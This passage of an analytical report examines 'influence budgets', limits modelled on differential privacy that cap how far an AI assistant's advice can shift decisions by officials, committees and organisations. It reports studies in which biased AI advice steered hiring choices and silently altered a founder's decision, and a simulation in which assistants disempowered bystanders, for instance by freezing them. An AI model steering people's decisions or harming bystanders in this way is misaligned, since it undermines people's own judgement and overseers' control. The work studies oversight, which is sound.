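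The total variation distance between the two groups' actions is about 77 percentage points. The second group rated the assistant as no more inclined to change their minds than the first group did, and 11 of the 45 people who sent the suspension said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Participants could ask for changes but couldn't edit the letter themselves, so officials who can edit their own letters might do better. The substitution was plausible, since when Yang had six real models help a founder who had decided to keep a company private, 36 of 90 responses turned the decision into a pause or a delay.

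*BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment with a similarly large effect. People chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates without AI, but when a biased AI advised them, they picked candidates from the group it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time.

Effects in real courts look smaller. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a Utah trial of 9,855 cases in which judges made bail decisions with or without a risk score based on age and criminal history. The score comes from a simple formula, not a language model, but the trial is close to a swap test of advice against no advice. Judges released 18.3 per cent of defendants without cash bail when they didn't see the score and 23.6 per cent when they did. The ratio gives an ε of at least 0.25, or about 0.18 after a conventional allowance for sampling error. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research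 on AI in judging, concludes that such tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The Utah effect would still exceed a budget of ε = 0.1.

Seeing the score also affected the Utah judges' decisions unevenly. The share of cases in which they imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release fell from 52.7 to 46.1 per cent, while the share in which they released someone against the recommendation stayed at about 5 per cent. A single compliance rate would not show this difference.

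Dependence on AI advice can be tested across a whole institution at conferences that review scientific papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports on an experiment at the machine-learning conference ICML, which randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One policy banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge the work. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0 and 26.5 per cent, and average scores were almost identical.

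The equal acceptance rates are some evidence that institutions can take in AI advice without their overall decisions changing, but the trial tested permission to use a model rather than the content of its advice. In a survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using one, which would shrink any measured difference between the groups. The rates could also be equal because AI assistance helped some papers and hurt others.

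Influence on the reviews themselves is easier to find. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews at another conference, ICLR, for AI feedback that asked reviewers to be clearer and more specific. Of the reviewers who received it, 26.6 per cent revised their text, compared with 9.4 per cent of the control group. The groups are not perfectly matched, because the system sent no feedback on reviews that were already good.

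*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis in which AI-assisted ICLR reviews gave higher scores than human reviews of the same papers and raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 per cent. Reviewers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so these results may partly reflect which reviewers chose to use it. On this evidence, a ministry could find substantial influence if it tested only its officials' drafts, but none if it tested only its average approval rate.

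### The range of advice a vendor allows

A swap test can also mislead if it changes only the prompt. In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, tested which recommendations models can produce once vendors have configured them. He wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and one that put the firm's interests first. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing or stop to find the source. He asked each model 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition.

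With neutral wording, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cautious option every time. Under pressure, gpt-5-mini's majority answer switched in 15 of 60 combinations of dilemma and pressure, and Claude's switched in 1 of 60. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, was tested before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Counting only the dilemmas where each version initially favoured caution, the raw version switched in 20 of 30 combinations and the trained version in 5 of 57.

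Nobody acted on these recommendations, so the study measures the models, not their influence on people. It still matters for designing a swap test. Suppose an official always follows an assistant that gives the same answer however she words the question. A test that varied only her wording would find no effect, even though the vendor's configuration would determine every decision, so the ministry would have to swap the model as well.

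Park found that swapping one version of Llama for another can reverse priorities. When he asked a raw version and a trained version to rank groups with competing claims on a company, the raw model put shareholders first in 69 per cent of answers and customers first in 8 per cent. The trained model put shareholders first in 28 per cent and customers first in 42 per cent.

### Correct advice is also influence

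Even if a test finds that the assistant shifts decisions, the ministry still doesn't know whether this is a problem, because good advice shifts them too. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve an expert's independent judgement only when it contradicts that judgement. A ministry that limited total variation to two points could therefore gain at most two points of accuracy from the assistant's advice.

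Accurate advice can also make decisions worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a decision-maker who receives advice and then chooses how much further information to pay for. The paper proves that informative advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision when there are only two possible states of the world, such as ill or healthy, but it can when there are three.

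In their example, a treatment helps a little in mild cases, helps a lot in severe ones and harms a third group. Without advice, the doctor orders tests. Advice can make her confident enough to skip them, even though they would have given her more information than the advice did. In the model, she interprets the advice correctly and weighs the cost of testing rationally, so her decisions can get worse even if she isn't gullible. The measure of decision quality doesn't count the effort she saves. Checking the assistant's memos for accuracy would miss this kind of harm.

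One possible reply is to budget only deviation from a reference answer. The ministry would choose a reference memo for each case, perhaps written by an independent panel, and limit how far the assistant's memo could move the decision from the outcome the reference memo would have produced. Advice that matched the reference would use none of the budget, however much it changed officials' minds. If every permitted memo keeps the decision within two points of the reference outcome, any two permitted memos lead to decisions within four points of each other, so the original kind of limit still holds at twice the size.

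Park's model includes something similar, a "deviation budget" that caps how far each AI system's recommendations can move from a baseline. The cap uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, a budget of 0.02 allows a shift of at most 10 percentage points in total variation. But the baseline is the vendor's own default, so a ministry that adopted this model would limit how far its own instructions could move the recommendations away from the vendor's priorities.

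The budget doesn't count the influence of whoever writes the reference memo. If that memo contains the drafting error in the rent bill, the assistant has to use some of its budget to correct the error but none to repeat it. A ministry that could get a reliable reference memo for every case would also have less need of the assistant.

The idea looks more workable for spot checks on questions with known answers. The ministry could plant wrong sums or repealed statutes in test files and count only the cases where the assistant's memo led officials away from the correct answer. It couldn't do this for the central question in the rent bill, how to weigh tenants' security against landlords' income, because parliament hasn't decided the answer yet.

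## What does a limit per user leave unprotected?

A limit per user would probably be the easiest influence budget to introduce, because vendors already keep records by account. The vendor could count every message to an account against one limit without deciding what an organisation is, which is a hard question even in privacy. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) asks whether the protected unit in a business database should be the company, its employees or its transactions, and warns that some choices give only "a superficial nominal guarantee".

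A limit per user also covers everything an official receives from the vendor's products, whether in a chat window, an email program or a word processor. Heavy users would not escape the limit by sending more queries. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (Rameshwar and Tandon, 2025) studies how to publish an average when some people contribute far more records than others. Its best method leaves most people's records unchanged and gives every heavy contributor the same total allowance, spread over all their records. For a single average with ε = 0.1, it restricts only the 19 heaviest contributors. A per-user influence budget would likewise require each message to have less effect on an official who gets 3,000 of them, but a vendor can't trim a message's effect the way a statistician trims a number.

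The user is also the natural unit if the aim is to let people make up their own minds. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the act's explanatory text, identifies the problem as techniques that impair people's autonomy and free choices. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from a German regulator, gives the aim as preventing systems from reducing individuals to mere tools. However, the ban's wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, extends beyond the user, covering the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons" and harm to people other than the one manipulated. Unlike an influence budget, the ban does not restrict honest advice.

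An account does not always correspond to one person, since some people have several accounts and others share one. Ponomareva and colleagues write that true person-level privacy would need stable identifiers for every person connected with every record, which real datasets essentially never have. In *We Need a Standard* (2025), which gathers experts' views on how to label privacy guarantees, one expert mentions companies that claim user-level protection but mean protection per device. If each device or account had its own limit, an official with the assistant on a laptop, a phone and a private account would have a total ε of 0.3 instead of 0.1. That error is small compared with what can happen when many users take a decision together.

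### A committee vote

Suppose 101 members of a committee vote on the rent bill by simple majority. Without the assistant, each member would vote for it with probability 0.50, independently of the others. The assistant's memos favour the bill and raise each probability to 0.52. This makes a "yes" more likely by a factor of 0.52/0.50 and a "no" less likely by a factor of 0.50/0.48, so ε is about 0.041 for each member's vote. A member who voted on 50 such bills would change her vote on one of them, on average.

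The expected number of "yes" votes is 52.52, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 5.02. The bill needs 51 votes. In the normal approximation, the cut-off of 50.5 lies 0.40 standard deviations below the mean, so the bill passes with probability 66 per cent instead of 50. In a larger committee, the expected lead grows in proportion to the number of members, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root:

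| Members | Chance that one member's vote decides an evenly split committee | Favoured side's chance of a majority | Ceiling from the group privacy theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 8 per cent | 66 per cent | 99.2 per cent |
| 1,001 | 2.5 per cent | 90 per cent | 100 per cent, for any practical purpose |
| 10,001 | 0.8 per cent | 99.997 per cent | 100 per cent, for any practical purpose |

The committee is hypothetical, and nobody has shown that an assistant moves every member of a real one by two points. The arithmetic comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, under which a large group almost always chooses correctly if each voter is independently slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The same arithmetic applies to whichever side the assistant favours, whether or not that side is right.

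The ceiling in the last column is close to useless even for 101 members. The total ε is 101 × 0.041, or about 4.1, so the chance of defeat could fall by a factor of up to 62, from 50 to 0.8 per cent. Some voting rules reach this limit. If the bill failed only when all 101 members voted against it, the assistant would reduce the chance of defeat from 0.50^101 to 0.48^101, the full factor of 62. Under simple majority, the assistant reduces it by a factor of only about 1.5.

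Much of the gap disappears if ε measures each member's effect on the committee's decision instead of on her own vote. Moving one member by two points matters only when her vote is decisive, so it changes the bill's chances by about 0.16 points. If the assistant can at most move members from 0.50 to 0.52, this ε is at most 0.0043, and the group privacy theorem then gives a ceiling of about 68 per cent, close to the true 66. But the ministry would have to calculate this ε from the voting rule and the members' probabilities, because detecting a 0.16-point change in a swap test would take about 1.5 million decisions per arm.

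Russo's lemma, as stated in *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (Kalai and Lifshitz, 2025), says that when every member's probability of voting "yes" rises together, the chance of a "yes" result rises at a rate equal to the sum of the members' influences. A member's influence is the probability that changing her vote would change the result. With 101 members and an even split, the influences add up to about 8, so the bill's chances initially rise about eight times as fast as each member's probability of voting "yes". With 10,001 members, they initially rise about eighty times as fast.

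When members vote independently and are equally likely to vote "yes" or "no", each has some chance of casting the deciding vote. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves that, for an odd number of members, simple majority gives the largest sum of these chances of any yes-or-no rule in which an extra "yes" vote never changes the result from "yes" to "no". If one member decided everything, the sum would be 1. Simple majority, the usual rule for committees, is therefore the most sensitive of these rules to a slight, equal push on every member of an evenly split body.

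### From a committee limit to a limit per member

A ministry could instead set a limit for the whole committee and derive each member's limit from it. Suppose the committee's limit is ε = 0.1 and the members are again evenly split. The bill's chance of defeat may then fall from 50 per cent to no lower than 45.2 per cent, so its chance of passing may rise to at most 54.8 per cent.

If the ministry knows nothing about the voting rule, it has to divide the total ε of 0.1 equally among the 101 members. Each member then gets an ε of about 0.001, so her probability can move by 0.05 percentage points. With the exact calculation, the ministry can divide the permitted rise of 4.8 points by 8 and allow each member about 0.6 points, twelve times as much. For 1,001 members, the two allowances are 0.005 and 0.19 points, a ratio of about 38. The ratio grows with the square root of the committee's size.

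The larger allowance depends on the even split as well as on the voting rule. If each member supports the bill with probability 0.40, it passes only about 2 per cent of the time. A limit of ε = 0.1 then allows that probability to rise by about a tenth, and the exact allowance per member falls from 0.6 to 0.2 percentage points. A committee that considers both close bills and bills with little chance of passing would need the smaller figure for both, unless it set a new limit for each bill.

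### When members influence each other

Both allowances also depend on how the votes are related. The exact allowance assumes that votes are independent, as Condorcet's theorem does. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call this assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a replacement theorem in which large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong.

Correlated votes can weaken the assistant's influence. Suppose the morning's news either raises or lowers all 101 members' chances of supporting the bill by ten points, with equal probability. With the assistant's two points added, each member supports the bill with probability 0.62 on a good day and 0.42 on a bad one. The bill then passes about 99 per cent of the time on good days and 5 per cent on bad ones, or 52 per cent overall. The assistant raises the bill's chance of passing by about two points instead of sixteen, because the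 news usually determines the outcome.

Correlation can also make an unlikely result much more likely. Suppose each member of a committee supports a bill with probability 0.30. If an assistant raises that to 0.32 for each member independently, the chance of a majority is about 1 in 10,000. Each member's record would show the same two-point shift if the whole committee ignored the assistant 97 per cent of the time and all voted for the bill on its advice the other 3 per cent, but the bill would then pass about 3 per cent of the time. A limit per user treats the two cases as equal. Whether a ministry is closer to the first or the second depends partly on whether its officials all receive the same advice from the same model.

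Members who persuade each other can spread the assistant's influence further. Suppose each member moves by two points because of her own memos, plus half the average shift she sees in her colleagues. If the assistant advises only one member, she moves by about two points. If it advises everyone, the shift s satisfies s = 2 + s/2, so each member moves by four points and the bill passes 79 per cent of the time. A test on one member at a time would measure only half the shift that occurs when the whole committee uses the assistant.

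The group privacy theorem doesn't assume independent votes, so it can still apply here. However, the per-user limit would then have to cover an official's entire effect on the decision, including her effect through colleagues she persuades, so limiting only her own vote is not enough.

### Unequal power

One vote can also matter much more than another. The Banzhaf index measures voting power as the probability that changing one person's vote would change the result if everyone else voted by tossing a fair coin. This equals a member's influence in an evenly split committee, which is about 8 per cent for each of the 101 members under simple majority.

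Kalai and Lifshitz describe a voting rule under which the majority wins if its lead is large enough, and otherwise one voter, the "judge", decides alone. For a committee of 101 with the chair as judge, their formula lets the chair decide whenever the lead is smaller than 22 votes. The chair's Banzhaf index is then about 98 per cent, and every other member's is about 0.6 per cent. If the assistant dictated the chair's vote and everyone else tossed a coin, the assistant's side would win 99 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent if it dictated an ordinary member's vote instead. In both cases, a register of users would show one person in 101 under the assistant's control.

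The Shapley–Shubik index gives the same chair much less power, about 23 per cent, and each other member 0.8 per cent. It can be calculated by averaging a voter's influence over every possible level of support, from certain rejection to certain approval. The chair's score is lower because when most members agree, the lead is usually too large for the chair to change the result. To choose between the indices, the ministry would have to look at how close its past votes were.

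A per-user limit could take account of unequal power if it applied to the committee's decision. With ε = 0.1 and an even split, the assistant could then move the chair's probability by only about five percentage points, while an ordinary member could follow its advice fully. But a vendor that sees only accounts doesn't know which account is the chair's, so it would probably have to limit the effect on each user's own behaviour. A voting index also assigns no power to the official who merges the memos before the committee meets, since she has no vote.

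A limit that covers nearly all users can fail for a similar reason. Suppose a committee has 10,001 members, and a vendor meets its limit for 98 per cent of them, who vote by tossing coins, but dictates the votes of the other 200. The vendor's side wins about 98 per cent of the time.

Changing the voting rule can reduce this risk but not remove it. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026), in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, cite a 1988 theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial about rules that turn n yes-or-no votes into a decision. If the two outcomes are equally likely, some group of the order of n/log n voters can almost always force the outcome it wants, provided it votes last and has seen the other votes. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani prove a similar result for members who send messages of any length, which is closer to how a ministry works. In that case, some group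 of the order of n/√(log n) members can almost always force at least one of the two outcomes.

The restriction to one result is necessary because some procedures make a proposal easy to block but hard to push through. In one example, each of n members draws a number from 0 to n − 1, and the proposal passes only if nobody draws zero. With 101 members, it passes 37 per cent of the time. An assistant that controlled one member could always block the proposal, but controlling ten members would raise the proposal's chance of passing only to 40 per cent. The theorems don't specify their constants, so they don't give a safe number of users for a particular ministry.

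Spreading power more evenly can also make a vote easier to swing by slightly influencing everyone. Kalai and Lifshitz prove that if no voter has much power on the Shapley–Shubik index, a small rise in everyone's support is enough to turn near-certain rejection into near-certain approval. In the two committees of 101, when the assistant raises every member's probability of supporting the bill from 0.50 to 0.52, the bill's chances rise by about three points if the chair decides close votes, and by sixteen under simple majority. A ministry that removed the chair's special power would therefore be safer from an assistant that captured one person, but more exposed to one that slightly influenced everybody.

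### People who never used the assistant

A limit per user does not protect a tenant who has never used the assistant from the effects of the rent bill, because the assistant sends her no messages to limit. If the assistant's text counted toward the limit for everyone who read it, the limit would also cover colleagues who see a pasted paragraph, but not the tenant. Counting this way would require a record of who read what.

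Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study how an assistant that serves one person can reduce another's control over events. They give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This leaves her colleagues fewer rooms to choose from, but the assistant may never change the manager's mind about anything, so a limit on its influence over her would not detect the problem.

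They tested the idea in 400 randomly generated layouts of a simulated five-by-five grid. A user and a bystander each tried to reach goals while an assistant moved boxes that could block their way. The researchers trained the assistant either to work out and serve the user's goal or to increase the user's "empowerment", a measure of how much an agent's actions determine where it ends up. Depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts.

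The most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps, produced both extremes. It disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of layouts when it served the user's inferred goal, often by freezing the bystander near the user, and in 27 per cent of the same layouts when it maximised the user's empowerment. So the harm depended heavily on what the researchers trained the assistant to do, as well as on what it could do.

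Most of the other rates lie between 43 and 61 per cent and are harder to interpret. The paper counts any loss of empowerment, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them would score about 50 per cent. The paper also compares the trained assistant with a random one. In some layouts the bystander starts out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes free the bystander. The simulation also contains no people, advice or institutions, so its rates can't be applied to a ministry.

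Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The method also requires the assistant to know who the bystanders are and what they can do, which would be difficult for a rent bill that affects every tenant in the country.

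## What changes when the organisation is the protected unit?

An organisation-level limit sets one budget for all the messages that the organisation's members receive. Under this limit, replacing everything the assistant wrote to the ministry's 400 officials about the rent bill could change the minister's decision by no more than the budget allows, however well the new messages are coordinated.

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, explain the privacy of the US census with the same kind of thought experiment. They ask what the Census Bureau would have published if it had replaced one respondent's record with another chosen beforehand. Only what that replacement changes can count as a breach of her privacy. A study that ended in 1972 linked smoking to cancer. Its findings may raise the insurance premiums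 of a smoker born later, but the study didn't breach his privacy because it never had his data. An organisation-level limit leaves out indirect effects in the same way. If the assistant has persuaded journalists that rents are too low, officials may pick up the idea from the newspapers, and replacing the ministry's own messages would not remove it.

The main argument for protecting the organisation is that institutions act through joint decisions. In the committee of 101, shifting each member's chance of voting yes by two percentage points shifted the bill's chance of passing by sixteen, and an organisation-level limit applies directly to that sixteen-point change. The limit also covers influence that passes through the official who merges the memos but has no vote, or through members persuading each other, because it applies however the influence reaches the decision.

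The drawback is that a large organisation has to spread one budget over more decisions. Suppose every public body gets ε = 1 a year across all its decisions. A town council that takes 50 decisions can allow 0.02 for each, which lets the assistant move an evenly balanced decision by about one percentage point. A ministry that takes 5,000 can allow 0.0002 for each, or about a hundredth of a point. If each decision has some randomness of its own and both bodies accept a δ of one in a million, advanced composition raises these allowances to about 0.026 and 0.0026. The ministry's allowance is then a tenth of the council's instead of a hundredth, but the assistant could still move an evenly balanced ministry decision by only about 0.13 points.

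### Official statistics about firms

Statistical agencies have protected organisations' data for decades. US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing information that could disclose a particular person's or business's data, as Finley, Caruso and colleagues (2024) note in *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy*. The usual unit in business statistics is the establishment, a single place of work such as one restaurant in a chain. A firm owns one or more establishments.

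Methods designed to protect people work badly for organisations because one employer can dominate a total. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Disneyland Resort, which has about 36,000 employees in Orange County, California. At ε = 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of about 14 is enough to hide one employee in a count. Anyone who knew the other employers' figures could then work out the size of Disneyland's staff to within a few dozen people, although the company seems to round the number to the nearest thousand. Hiding the whole resort at the same ε would require noise with a standard deviation of about 509,000. Even at ε = 1, it would be about 51,000, which is more than the resort employs.

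Agencies mostly avoid the problem by withholding figures. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) from over 10 million establishments. It suppresses around 60 per cent of the about 3.6 million statistics in the census tables.

Some official statistics link workers to their employers, and the law protects both. Standard differential privacy doesn't capture requirements that involve two kinds of entity, according to *Customizing differential privacy to meet legal interpretations of privacy*, a summary from the company Tumult Labs. So in 2017, Samuel Haney and co-authors, one of whom co-founded Tumult Labs, set separate requirements for workers and firms. Webb and colleagues describe the aim for firms as stopping outsiders from estimating a firm's totals to within a given percentage.

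The ministry would need two limits for a similar reason. A limit on its decisions also limits how much any one official's messages can affect those decisions, because changing one person's messages is a special case of changing everyone's. But the assistant could still reshape an official's opinions, as long as the ministry's decisions stayed within the budget. To protect her judgement as well, the ministry would have to add a per-user limit on her behaviour.

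### Weaker guarantees for larger firms

One way to handle dominant firms is to let the privacy guarantee weaken as firm size increases. *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy* (Seeman, Sexton and colleagues, 2023) uses a public formula to set each record's privacy loss. A firm can calculate its own loss from the formula, but the agency doesn't publish individual losses, which could reveal a firm's size. The paper's method, unit splitting, breaks a large record into small pieces and adds noise suited to a single piece. All of a firm's pieces change together, so by group privacy the firm's loss ρ grows with the square of the number of pieces.

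Finley and colleagues apply the method to an invented table of six employers, splitting each into pieces of at most 10 employees. An employer with 10,000 staff becomes 1,000 pieces and has a million times the privacy loss of one with five staff. They propose methods whose privacy loss grows more slowly as employers get larger. One takes the fourth root or the logarithm of the true total, adds Gaussian noise and converts the result back. A large employer changes the root of a total much less than the total itself.

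| Employees | Loss (ρ) with splitting | Loss with fourth root | Loss with logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 12.5 | 10.6 |

Finley and colleagues print 1.6 for the largest employer, but their own formula gives 10.6. Even the slower methods don't really hide this employer, because a loss of 12.5 allows a shift of up to five standard deviations of the noise, which an observer would notice almost every time.

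The slower methods also make the published total much less accurate. For the six employers, which have 10,070 staff in total, the paper's formulas put the standard deviation of the error at about 7 with splitting, 8,800 with the fourth root and 74,000 with the logarithm. The settings are only illustrative. As the total grows, the fourth root's error falls as a percentage of it, but the logarithm's error stays at the same percentage.

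### The proposal for the quarterly census

Webb and colleagues object that strictly weaker guarantees for some firms are hard to justify as public policy. They also point out that a large employer's existence is publicly known, so an agency needn't hide it. They propose protecting the employer's exact size instead.

Each establishment gets an interval around its true figure, containing all values whose square root is within 0.5 of the true figure's square root. For a shop with 3 employees the interval runs from 1.5 to 5, and for Disneyland from about 35,810 to 36,190. *Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data* (2026), the published version, explains that small establishments need more protection in percentage terms and large ones need more in absolute numbers. The square root also matches how precisely an outsider could estimate an employer's size without the census, since an estimate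 from a random survey of local residents would have an error roughly proportional to the square root of that size.

A parameter μ (mu), the same for every establishment, sets the strength of the guarantee. Telling apart two values in one interval must be at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. The guarantee for large employers is therefore equally strong but differs in scope. If the agency wanted to hide whether an establishment exists, group privacy would have to cover every step from its true size down to zero. That takes 4 steps for the shop and 380 for Disneyland, so the larger employer is still far less protected on this older question.

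To publish totals, the method makes a noisy estimate of each establishment's size and uses it to calculate an upper bound that is very likely to hold. It then bases the noise in each total on the largest establishment in the group. Webb and colleagues tested this on confidential QCEW data for one state. Its estimate of total employment was 118 too low, while a simpler method whose noise depends on the whole group was 6,198 too low. Among industry groups, all but the smallest had totals within 3 per cent of the true figure.

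The county results are harder to interpret. The median error was −11, but the mean was −4,331. If the counties add up to the state, their errors should total −118, which is impossible with that mean. The guarantee is also fairly weak. The total μ was about 2.28, so an observer who accepts false alarms 5 per cent of the time could tell two values in the same interval apart in up to 74 per cent of cases. Still, the usual approach of hiding every establishment's presence equally did much worse at a similar μ. When Webb and colleagues tried it in synthetic data for New Jersey and Rhode Island, the noise left the data "fairly useless".

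### Should large institutions have weaker limits?

The statisticians' reasons for giving large firms weaker privacy guarantees don't carry over well to influence. Finley and colleagues suggest that large firms may expect less confidentiality because they often have to make public statements about their figures, but a ministry that publishes its staff numbers is no safer from steering. Larger institutions' decisions also tend to affect more people. A one-percentage-point shift in the probability of a decision changes the outcome for 40 people on average when a town council decides for 4,000 tenants, and for 40,000 when a ministry decides for 4 million.

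A ministry could reply that it has more use for good advice and that one budget for 5,000 decisions would leave the assistant almost useless. This is a serious argument for relaxing the limit somewhere, but a larger ε for the whole ministry would relax it for every decision, including the rent bill. Webb and colleagues separate what a guarantee covers from how strong it is. Parliament could do likewise by setting the same ε for every institution and letting a large one exempt named classes of routine decisions, such as parking permits. The ministry would then have to defend each exemption in public.

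### Where an organisation ends

Suppose the ministry owns a housing inspectorate, which has its own director and its own budget of 0.1. If both contribute to the rent bill, the same model can influence the bill through both, and the total ε is 0.2. Similarly, in business statistics, a guarantee of μ for one establishment becomes 10μ for a firm whose ten establishments all change together. (Webb and colleagues multiply by one less than the number of establishments, but their chain of datasets also has one fewer change.) The ministry and its inspectorate could share a budget for the rent bill and have separate budgets for decisions that each takes alone, regardless of the legal tests of ownership.

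An organisation could get more budget by splitting, unless the new agencies had to keep sharing the old budget for any decision they make together. Without that rule, four new agencies with a budget of 0.1 each could together use 0.4 on a bill they draft jointly. Slides from a conference of the FCSM, a US committee on official statistics, describe the same arithmetic for large establishments that a statistical agency splits into pieces. The agency knowingly accepts the higher total to get more accurate statistics, whereas a ministry might split precisely to loosen its limit.

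The assistant can also influence the ministry through a contractor. If a consultancy uses the same assistant to write the bill's impact assessment, a limit that covers only ministry staff would treat the assessment as an ordinary document. The ministry could require the consultancy to keep its report within a separate budget of, say, 0.1. By the rule about further processing, the consultancy's messages could then change the bill's chances through the report by a factor of at most 1.105. Adding the ministry's own budget would bring the total to 0.2. Alternatively, the limit could count the consultancy's staff as members of the ministry while they work on the bill.

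When a civil servant drafts a clause on her private account, the messages count towards the ministry's budget because the unit covers everything that members receive. This is hard to enforce because the vendor sees only a private customer. The ministry could reserve part of its budget for such use. In the evenly split committee of 101, moving one member by two points used about 0.0043 of a limit on the committee's decision, so ten members with private accounts would need a reserve of 0.043, nearly half of a budget of 0.1. That reserve would be enough only if the private advice moved each of the ten by at most two points, and nobody would be measuring whether it did.

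The limits for two organisations can add up when someone belongs to both. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues discuss a database that a curator divides into separate parts. When neighbouring databases differ by adding or removing one record, only one part changes, so the total guarantee is the largest ε of any part rather than the sum. Similarly, if the ministry and a city council share no staff or files and each has a limit of 0.1, changing the messages to one person affects only one of them, so the total is 0.1. For an adviser who works for both, the total is 0.2, because the messages she receives can affect both decisions.

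The rule about separate parts can fail when neighbouring databases differ by one changed record, because that record may move from one part to another. If the total number of records is fixed, publishing it reveals nothing, but publishing the number in each part reveals where the changed record went. An assistant that recommends which agency should handle an application creates the same problem. Each agency could stay within its budget for the applications it receives while the assistant largely determines which agency receives them.

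### Dividing the budget inside the organisation

The chain argument behind group privacy also works with unequal steps. The ministry can therefore divide ε among its officials however it likes, as long as the shares add up to the total and each share covers the full effect that official's messages can have on the decision. With ρ, adding the shares isn't enough. The simplest bound Seeman and colleagues give for unequal guarantees multiplies their sum by the number of people.

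Dividing the limit equally restricts some people much more than others. Suppose the minister follows one draft chosen by lot, with a 50 per cent chance of picking the head of unit's draft and a 1 per cent chance of picking each of 50 officials' drafts. The ministry wants the assistant to move the bill's chances by no more than five percentage points in total, so each of the 51 people gets about 0.1 points. The assistant may then change an ordinary official's chance of recommending the bill by 9.8 points, but the head of unit's by only 0.2, so in practice the head of unit could hardly use it.

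If the ministry divides the five points by decision power instead, the head of unit gets half of them and each official gets 0.05. The assistant may then move everyone's recommendation by the same five points, but half of the permitted influence passes through one person, who becomes an obvious target for anyone who wants to steer the bill. The total effect on the bill is at most five points under either rule, so the choice is between giving the head of unit useful advice and spreading the risk. To divide the points by power, the ministry must also know how much power each person has, which is hard without a lottery.

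The ministry can also divide the budget according to the stakes of each decision. Suppose it has a total ε of 1 to share between the rent bill, which affects 4 million tenants, and 99 routine rules, which affect 10,000 tenants each. All the decisions are evenly balanced. The last column of the table gives the largest number of tenants, on average, for whom the assistant could change the outcome.

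| Rule for dividing the budget | ε for the rent bill | ε for each routine rule | Tenants affected, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.01 | 0.01 | 25,000 |
| More for higher stakes, in proportion | 0.80 | 0.002 | 1.1 million |
| Less for higher stakes, in proportion | 0.000025 | 0.0101 | 5,000 |

The same numbers limit both harm and benefit, so the best rule depends on whether the ministry trusts the advice. A ministry that trusts it should give most of the budget to the rent bill, where good advice helps the most people, but would then have little reason to adopt a limit at all. If the ministry doesn't trust the advice, giving less of the budget to higher-stakes decisions cuts the possible harm to a fifth of what equal shares allow, and the routine rules lose nothing. However, officials would have to write the rent bill almost without the assistant.

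Someone would also have to rank the decisions before anyone asked the assistant about them. Under this last rule, a head of unit who wanted more help from it would have a reason to describe her file as routine.

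## Can influence be budgeted for a whole society?

A ministry can list its staff and its decisions, but a society-wide limit would have to cover every message an assistant sends to anyone and every outcome those messages might affect. The obvious way to build such a limit is to combine per-user limits. Suppose an assistant has a billion users and a limit of ε = 0.01 for each, so the messages to one user can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 1 per cent. By the group privacy theorem, the limit for all users together is ε = 10 million, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to e^(10,000,000), a number with about 4.3 million digits.

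Adding a δ of one in a million to each user's limit makes this worse, because the theorem then gives no limit for groups larger than about 920 people. A limit in percentage points still works for larger groups, but if each user's messages could change the probability of an election result by one in a million, the limit for a million users would be 100 percentage points, which allows any change.

The vendor would need a per-user ε of 10^−10 to get ε = 0.1 for a billion users from per-user limits alone. Nobody could check a number that small, because a swap test on evenly balanced elections would take about 1.6 × 10^21 elections in each arm.

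The original limit of 0.01 is also looser than it sounds. If 30 million people voted by tossing coins, an assistant that dictated one person's vote could change the probability of either result by a factor of only about 1.0003, which uses 3 per cent of the limit for that person.

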